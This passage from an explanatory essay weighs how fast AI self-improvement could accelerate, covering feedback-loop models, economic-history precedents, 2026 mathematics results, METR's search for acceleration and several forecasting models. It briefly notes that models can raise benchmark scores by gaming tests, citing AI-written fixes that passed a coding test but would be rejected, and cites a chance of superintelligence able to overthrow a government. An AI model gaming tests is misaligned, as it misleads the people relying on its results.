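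The feedback equation ignores this delay because it treats improvement as continuous. With the delay included, software can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord finds that the margin is narrow, since the cycles shrink too slowly if the nth takes 1/n years but fast enough if it takes 1/n^1.01 years. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop that shrinks fast enough. Computers double in speed after two years, the AI researchers running on them need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, so that speed reaches infinity after four years.

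Nobody expects training time to shrink to nothing, but a minimum time between AI generations wouldn't necessarily slow takeoff much. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, if researchers use each AI for three months before replacing it, ten doublings take about 37 months instead of 35. The continuous equation reaches infinity after about 46 months. With three-month cycles, software has doubled about 19 times by then, a roughly 460,000-fold improvement.

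A shortage of data could also slow research. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that text from the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI research has an advantage because agents can try a change, measure the result and learn from it. Chan and colleagues consider this harder in fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

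### More AI researchers or better ones

The feedback equation includes the number of AI researchers the chips can run but not how good they are. Ord therefore describes the result as an explosion of labour, and thinks the model is something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

Tadepalli argues that ignoring differences in researchers' ability can make an explosion look easier than it is. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord's argument applies to models in which AI can already do research as well as a person, whereas Tadepalli's applies to the period when some tasks still need people.

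In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and progress requires all of them. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, people still have to finish the remaining tasks, which limits progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower improvement limits how fast research progresses.

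For the returns on efficiency, he uses the 1.07 calculated above. To estimate the returns on capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to training compute. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting returns on capability are 3.45, well above the required 1.

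Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

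The capability estimate of 3.45 looks uncertain. The figure of 60% depends on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks that took more than one hour lowers the estimated returns to about 1.4.

Tadepalli also relies on an earlier finding that time horizons double equally fast at 50% and 80% reliability. But in OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, the task length at 50% success more than doubled while the length at 80% hardly grew. Using the slower growth would give capability returns of about 0.6, too low for an explosion. The 80% figures are rough and come from a single company, but they are a reason to doubt that efficiency is the only weak point.

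Two of the model's omissions work in opposite directions. Tadepalli leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion that his model allows. He also treats AI that becomes much better than people at choosing research directions as merely more efficient, while some forecasters expect that kind of judgement to drive much of the acceleration.

### The economists' case for diminishing returns

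*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, makes the best-known case that research gets harder. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the time they wrote, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity across many industries.

In the chip example, density doubled about 20 times over roughly four decades while research effort doubled just over four times, which puts r at about 5, above the threshold of 1. The measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so r would be lower for researchers alone. Even so, ideas can get much harder to find while returns stay high enough for an AI workforce to accelerate progress. Almost everyone in this debate accepts that b is above zero, but they disagree about how a compares with b.

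Luis Garicano and Alex Imas apply the argument to AI itself. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, they accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports a related reply to METR's study of Anthropic: the company's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

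A rising cost per unit of progress is good evidence that money alone won't produce an explosion. It is weaker evidence about research by AI, because most past spending bought chips for work that people directed. If AI labour becomes far cheaper than human labour, the cost of a given amount of research could fall even as ideas get harder to find. Experiments would still need compute, so the economists' case is strongest if researchers are a poor substitute for chips.

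The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, compares AI research with mathematics, as Pachocki does. Both reward persistence and combining ideas from different fields, and both have answers that a computer can check. Patel estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. This estimate covers only the amount of work, and the return on that work could still be low.

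*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu and eight co-authors, 2026) is the fullest economic treatment so far. It breaks the feedback into separate links, such as the effect of better models on algorithmic progress and the effect of better algorithms on the next models. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and the strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose a loop has two links, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.6, for a product of 0.3. An initial 10% improvement leads to a further 3%, then about 1%, and the total levels off at about 14%. With a product above 1, each round would be larger than the one before.

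By their rough calculation, the loops aren't yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but they seem to be getting stronger. Naam also thinks the feedback is too weak, though he puts more weight on how much stronger it would have to get. The paper first appeared in July, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the calculation probably misses some of the recent strengthening.

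In a research note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They discuss several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute or experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their view also seems a fair reading of the evidence on r.

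Wu and colleagues also allow for AI that gets better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. Robin Hanson takes this possibility seriously in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, suggesting that recent gains could reflect a one-time jump, developers tuning models to the tests, or more compute for reinforcement learning. Even if the gains are real, he doubts that rapid progress in mathematics and coding would soon transform other jobs. If he is right, r could be above 1 for AI research while takeoff in the rest of the economy remained slow.

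## What do past technological take-offs show?

Because estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, some forecasters also look at how fast earlier technologies took off. Their forecasts depend heavily on which precedent they pick. World output could start doubling every few weeks if the next change in economic growth is like the last two, but most businesses will take decades to benefit much from AI if it spreads the way electric motors did.

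### Hanson's growth eras

The most dramatic forecast based on economic history comes from Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which models world output over the last two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the figures come from population estimates, on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence for a long time. A model with a few eras of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before, fitted the 54 data points with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single curve accelerating towards infinity.

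| Era | Doubling time of world output | Speed compared with the era before | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 so far |

The world economy doubles in about 15 years. In Hanson's model, this differs from the industrial era's doubling time because the world is still in the middle of a long, gradual transition to that era.

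Hanson assumed that the next era would speed growth up by about as much as earlier transitions had, which implies that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, puts the doubling time at between a week and a month. If the change came as gradually as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and two years later it might have grown a million-fold. Hanson thinks only an innovation that replaces or greatly improves human labour could speed growth up this much, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

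The forecast is much less precise than it looks. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. Applying the same reasoning to that model gives a next doubling time of under three weeks to four years. The start date of the next era is even less certain. Some of his calculations put it in 1963, 1976 or 1996, and others give dates from 2032 to 2162.

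Hanson tested both models using only data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. But industrialisation was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show that either model could have predicted a new era before it began.

Forecasters have only two transitions between human economies to extrapolate from, and Hanson may have misread them. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the fast growth of the last two centuries could be a new mode of growth or the latest part of one continuous acceleration. If it is part of a continuous acceleration, it gives no reason to expect another sudden switch. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses the past transitions only for a first estimate, a doubling time of days to weeks, and then adjusts it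 for how hard it is to keep improving intelligence. The final estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, which seems reasonable for a forecast that starts from two cases.

### Sudden jumps in single technologies

World output combines thousands of technologies, so it can hide sudden changes in any one of them. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for such changes. The researchers collected examples of technologies that might have improved abruptly, found historical data for 38 trends, and measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier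 trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all of them. These events included the building of an Egyptian pyramid, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this is only a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate study, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

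A forecaster could use the survey to estimate the odds of a jump in AI progress from either how often past jumps happened or how much of the progress they supplied. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% in a decade, and these jumps supplied an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. If AI makes as much progress in ten years as older technologies made in centuries, the yearly rate will greatly underestimate the chance of a jump.

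Some of the jumps happened when a steadily improving technology became usable for something new. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. By 1919, aircraft had the range to cross the Atlantic, and they did so about four times as fast as any liner. The speed record for the crossing jumped by about 350 years of progress, even though aircraft had been improving gradually. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted the later jump that came with intercontinental missiles by watching rockets get faster.

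AI agents could cross a similar threshold. As long as a person has to check most of their work, better agents save only a limited amount of time. If they became reliable enough to run without checks, research might speed up abruptly after a fairly small improvement.

Progress often continued at a new pace after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. The survey's two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had no jumps of ten years or more.

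The history of ship sizes shows how extending an accelerating curve can produce a wrong forecast. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. But growth stalled, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

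### Electrification and the price of computation

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that took a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He found that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

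Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his explanation for the delay. Factories built for steam or water power still worked, and it didn't pay to replace them. Many owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. In the 1920s factories began to give each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the shift from 1880 to 1930 and found that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

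AI could follow a similar path in businesses that would have to reorganise their work to use it well. A later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends the comparison between electricity and computers against critics who think the two spread in very different ways. Noahpinion, citing research on electrification, adds that once a technology makes economic sense to adopt, its local effect on productivity tends to be rapid and soon over. Industries could therefore take a long time to adopt AI and then change quickly, one at a time.

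Electrification is a much worse guide to the pace inside AI companies. Their researchers already work on computers and can start using a new model as soon as it is ready. The companies have no equivalent of the old factory to write off, except perhaps chips that run new models badly.

Computation is a closer precedent, since engineers use computers to design better computers. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices by the cost of a given amount of calculation. Before the 1940s, productivity in computing grew by around 3% a year, about as fast as in the rest of the economy. The cost of a calculation then fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that, which means it halved about every 22 months and then about every 13.

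The pace of improvement in computing rose more than tenfold and stayed high for six decades, but it didn't keep accelerating. It slowed in the 1970s, peaked after 1985 and then slowed again. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that costs kept falling rapidly in this century, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. People still did most of the research in those years, so this history is only moderate evidence about a feedback loop in which computers do nearly all of it. Over the same period, productivity growth slowed in many countries, even though computing became far cheaper.

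Nordhaus's best estimate for the break in the trend is 1944, but even with sixty years of later data he couldn't reliably distinguish that year from the years around it. Anyone looking for a turning point in AI progress in late 2025 has only about one year of later data.

His results also depend on how he measured performance. From 1969 to 2004, the official US price index for computers fell by 23% a year relative to other prices, while his measure fell by 50% to 58%. Over 35 years, the official rate would make computers about 3,000 times cheaper, compared with about 40 million times at the lower of his two rates.

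### The atomic bomb as a hidden build-up

Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, built by a secret programme that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

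Part of the suddenness came from physics. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, called the critical mass, and a country with half of that has no weapon. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that people attribute too much to this threshold and forget how much work went into producing the material. Another replies that anyone can make history look smooth by picking a convenient measure and period. Both have a point. Production had to grow step by step, but nobody outside the programme could see those steps in the power of the world's weapons.

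Some clues did reach outsiders. Physicists in the United States and Britain largely stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the lack of fission papers in their journals, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. The American project's industrial demand also left traces, as it employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and borrowed over 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury for the magnets that separated uranium.

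These clues revealed much less than they might seem to in hindsight. From a gap in the journals, a reader could guess that a project existed, but not its design, size or when it would succeed. Soviet leaders learned much of that from spies. The industrial demand was hard to interpret during a war in which many secret projects needed workers and metal, and most of the workers didn't know what they were making. German physicists had access to the same journals as Flerov before the silence began, but several of them, interned in England in August 1945, at first refused to believe the Americans had built a bomb.

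Outsiders today can see more of the industrial build-up, because AI data centres are visible from space and chip makers publish their sales. Missing publications are probably weaker evidence than they were in 1942, because AI companies keep their methods secret for ordinary commercial reasons, and their silence looks much the same whether or not they have found something important.

### Mathematics in 2026

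AI's progress in mathematics is the most recent precedent and one of the fastest. In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel remarked that, as far as he knew, language models hadn't made a single new discovery (quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). Thirteen months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

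Bigger results followed quickly. An early version of Astra found all ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with about $2,000 worth of tokens. In September an unreleased model solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Later that month OpenAI said a model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

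On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt, while the Navier-Stokes proof had taken a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had proofs that a computer could check.

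The mathematician Timothy Gowers said AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. METR mentions a result on the Riemann hypothesis that came about when an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself and left the mathematics to the model. It cautions that expertise can still enter such work through the choice of problems, the model's training and the checking of answers.

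The change may have looked more sudden than it was. A model that gets most of the way to a proof has not solved the problem, so the number of solved problems can stay at zero while the model improves. The number then rises quickly once the model can complete proofs, much as the speed record for crossing the Atlantic did once aircraft could fly that far.

Pachocki of OpenAI thinks AI research could change just as suddenly. He points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. A capable model might find many of them at once. Patel gives a more general reason. He thinks AI has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years wherever people can check answers and let it practise thousands of times.

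The usual reply is that proofs are easy to check, while researchers have to test new training methods on scarce chips. METR observes that results are easy to validate in most fields where a single number measures progress, while results in physics, chemistry and biology usually need qualitative judgment from other scientists. Even in mathematics, a computer can't determine whether a correct result is new or important.

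This objection is convincing for ideas that work only at large scale, but weaker for the many ideas researchers can test on a small model in minutes or hours. If quick checking were enough for rapid progress, AI should already have sped up work on small, easily measured computing problems.

### METR's search for acceleration

In August 2026, METR looked for such a speed-up by plotting every public series of discoveries its researchers could find and checking for changes in slope, especially around January 2026. They included advances by people as well as by AI, because AI could speed up discovery without getting the credit. A selection of their figures shows how much the fields differed.

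| Series | Earlier pace | Pace in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions from Ben Green's list of 100 mathematical problems | just under 2 a year | 3, one of them partial |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 rating points a year | no clear change |
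| Best proved speed limit for multiplying matrices | small gains since 2010 | no change |

METR concluded that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated. It found no clear acceleration in seven data series on optimisation (making programs or algorithms more efficient).

The larger counts partly reflect easier or less important discoveries. Most of the new flaws in cURL had low severity. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws reported grew by 45% on the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10%. Counts of papers are also a poor measure. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) found that research papers did not seem to contain more results than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

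The optimisation results are the most relevant to AI research. One series is from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. By August, people had credited five of the contest's improvements to AI, which made up a fairly small share of its total progress. Anyone can check an entry by running it, so easy checking evidently wasn't enough to produce a take-off like the one in mathematics.

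METR offers several possible explanations. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws than on these contests, or optimisation may be harder for current models. AI companies may also be finding better methods and keeping them secret. Google DeepMind has reported an AI-designed improvement that cut the time to train its Gemini model by 1%, and companies have little reason to publish larger improvements. If they are withholding better methods, public contests would be a misleading guide to progress inside the companies.

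Less than two months later, one of METR's flat series changed. It tracks an exponent, ω: the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers, each with n rows and columns, grows roughly as n^ω, so a lower exponent is better. Improvements since 2010 had lowered the record by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the October release lowered it to 2.25. That drop was about 50 times as large as the progress of the previous 14 years.

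By AI Impacts' method, the new exponent is equivalent to about 700 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend starts in 2010, but only about 13 years if it starts in 1969, when the record was 2.8074. The new method may also have no immediate practical effect, since nobody has found a case in which it is faster on a real computer.

One unreleased model overturned METR's finding for this series within weeks, which makes a public record that shows no improvement less reassuring. But the new exponent comes from a theorem, so it provides little evidence that working software will start to improve as quickly.

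### Which lessons hold up

With only two transitions between growth eras to study, a forecaster can't tell how much such speed-ups normally vary. AI Impacts' survey lists ten large jumps, but four are in speeds across the Atlantic, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence about technology.

People also remember successes better than failures, and they often remember successes as more sudden than they were. Penicillin caused no sudden break in the trend of American syphilis deaths. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was at most a moderate advance in how much cotton one person could process in a day, and the available data suggest that two lesser-known earlier machines brought larger jumps. Failures are also missing from OpenAI's October release. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems but didn't publish a list of those it failed to solve, so outsiders can't see which kinds of problem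 are still too hard.

The same invention can look revolutionary or unremarkable depending on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT by weight, but at first they weren't clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was an enormous advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Forecasts of takeoff speed have the same problem, because a model could improve greatly at proving theorems while hardly changing how fast a company can test a new chip.

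None of these technologies could both copy itself and do the research needed to improve itself. Computer worms copied themselves but did no research, and dynamos could do neither. This difference is a good reason not to treat electrification as evidence that AI must take off slowly, but it isn't enough to predict how fast AI will take off. That speed depends on how strong the feedback from self-improvement is and how much research has to wait for experiments.

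Whichever account of the past is correct, long-run growth has clearly accelerated before. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that this alone justifies giving explosive growth some probability, even for people who distrust every detailed model of it. The argument doesn't establish how much probability, but it is a reason not to assume that today's growth rate will continue just because it has been fairly steady since 1900.

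The jumps in flight and missiles also suggest that forecasters should track the abilities AI would need to cross a threshold, such as reliability on long tasks, as well as the final results. That would have worked for aircraft, whose speed and range were public, but not for the atomic bomb. For AI, it would depend on what companies disclose. Slow economic growth in the meantime would be weak evidence against a takeoff, since electric motors and computers both improved for many years before they had much effect on productivity.

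## How far do these unknowns move a forecast?

History gives only loose guidance, so most detailed forecasts of takeoff come from models of AI research itself. Forecasters run these models as Monte Carlo simulations. They choose a plausible range for each uncertain input, draw one value at random from each range, and calculate when a milestone would arrive given those values. They repeat this thousands of times, and the share of results that fall before 2030, for example, becomes the probability that the milestone arrives before then. The ranges are often guesses, and the simulation can't account for anything the equations leave out.

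### Davidson's 2023 model

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published Davidson's model in June 2023. The model treats takeoff as a distance that developers cover at some speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to training AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a 10,000-fold increase, though he thought anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible. The speed is how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run grows as methods and chips improve and spending rises.

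A gap of 10,000 is four factors of ten. Without any help from AI, Davidson expected developers to cover about half a factor of ten a year:

4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years

He then added the effects this sum omits. Bottlenecks in human investment raised the estimate to about 12 years, and letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy cut it to 5. The Monte Carlo simulation lowered the median to about 3 years, because in many draws AI was fairly easy to build, which ruled out a large gap, and in some it automated research sooner than other work.

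Of these inputs, the gap and the amount of automation affected the result most. With tenfold growth every two years, a 10-fold gap takes two years to cross and a 100-million-fold gap takes 16. The simulation's 80% interval for takeoff was 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's own interval was wider, from about four months to 20 years, because the model left out sudden jumps and the delays in training and deploying AI. He expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year.

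With Davidson's preferred settings, his model gave 2040 as the date for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that using the newer figures moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Updating two inputs that forecasters can at least partly measure moved the date by roughly a decade. The three-year takeoff is much harder to check because nobody has a good way to measure what share of cognitive tasks AI can do.

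### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, began with a different method. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next with no help from AI and no increase in training compute, and then how much AI would speed them up. They thought people would need 19 years to get from AI that matches the best human AI researcher to AI that is vastly better. AI would multiply the pace by 25 at the start of that step and by 250 at the end, so the 19 years would shrink to between four weeks and nine months.

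The next step, to superintelligence, would take people an estimated 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI able to do all of a company's coding would arrive in March 2027. Their median date for superintelligence was then April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

Their replacement for this forecast, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, has three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researchers (their skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results), and then improves itself without them. In the last stage, progress can keep accelerating through better taste alone if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In some simulations, AI goes from fully automating research to superintelligence within months, while in others progress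 slows until the developer gets more chips.

The model gave a 26% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of getting there in under three. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

The new model also put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Its builders said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

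The largest change came in November 2026, after METR assessed that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From those two figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7.

Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance. In August he had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep, would arrive before 2029. By November, every author of the update expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

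The update compares several ways of reaching a date for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 |
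| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

To get the February date, Lifland and colleagues ran the model as before and kept only the simulations that matched METR's finding. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining simulations.

The close agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the methods depend on data about a single company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.1. Discarding simulations also assumes that the equations are right and only the inputs were wrong. A model that assigned the truth such a low probability may well have a structural fault, but a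 search for one reached no firm conclusion.

Some people outside the project have similar expectations. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such short timelines as outliers even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think those risks are more likely a few years away.

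### Changing one assumption

A variant of the AI Futures Model shows how much a forecast can depend on a single skill. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) split research taste into parts that can improve at different rates. Suppose an AI finds a training method that raises a small model's score on a coding test. The developer has to know how much of the gain will survive in a full-sized model (transfer) and whether a higher score means a more useful model (validity).

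AI can learn to judge transfer fairly easily, because the developer can run the method at full scale and check the result. Validity is harder to learn to judge, because months of real use may be needed to show whether a model has improved, and a model can raise its score by gaming the test. For example, METR's *Notes* page reports that in a March 2026 check, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a standard coding test.

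The variant measures both skills in standard deviations of ability among human researchers. A gain of three standard deviations would take an average researcher to about the top 1 in 700, while a gain of half a standard deviation would take them to about the top third. The rates apply to each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and a calendar year can contain several years of such progress once AI speeds up research.

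| | Faster learning of validity | Slower learning of validity |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in judging transfer | 3 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
| Yearly gain in judging validity | 3 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | June 2027 | February 2029 |

The first date is close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. Cutting one rate to a sixth of its value delays the milestone by 20 months. Measured from November 2026, when ronbodkin published the variant, the wait grows from about 7 months to 27. That is less than six times as long because other parts of the research keep improving.

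No one has measured how fast AI gets better at judging validity, so 0.5 is an informed guess. The check on coding fixes shows that the problem exists but not how quickly it is shrinking. This variant is still more useful to a forecaster than another extrapolation of benchmark scores, because it identifies something to measure. If AI's predictions of what will work in real use improved as quickly as its predictions about larger training runs, the case for the later date would largely disappear.

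In the variant, compute grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, regardless of progress. That seems reasonable for two years, but a market crash could slow the growth and delay both dates.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, the one that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. Changing it could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he built an alternative with eight parameters that doesn't use time horizons. It has two equations:

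growth of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, and its growth is the amount added per year. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly further gains turn into automation.

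The model divides L by 1 − f because people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does 99% of the tasks, people can put 100 times as much work into each remaining one. But with α at 0.2, about the middle of Kwa's range, this makes research only about 2.5 times as fast. To be conservative, Kwa assumes that AI never automates every task and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another.

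His median date for 99% automation is still 2032, and most simulations show research output growing at least 300-fold by 2035. Rapid growth in compute and software is enough to produce this without a self-sustaining explosion.

The date depends most on β and v, although even a high β of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034. Depending on v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In Kwa's starting assumptions, software improves 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If it kept growing at that rate, going from 50% to 99% automation would take about 2.7 years with the fastest automation he allows and 7.5 years with the slowest.

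Labour's share of research matters surprisingly little, because AI increases labour and chip purchases increase compute, so both grow quickly. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates. He published it nine months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its starting values leave out the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast.

The model gives little information about what happens after research is almost fully automated. It doesn't include research taste as a separate skill, and Kwa warns that takeoff could be faster if AI became far better than people at choosing research directions.

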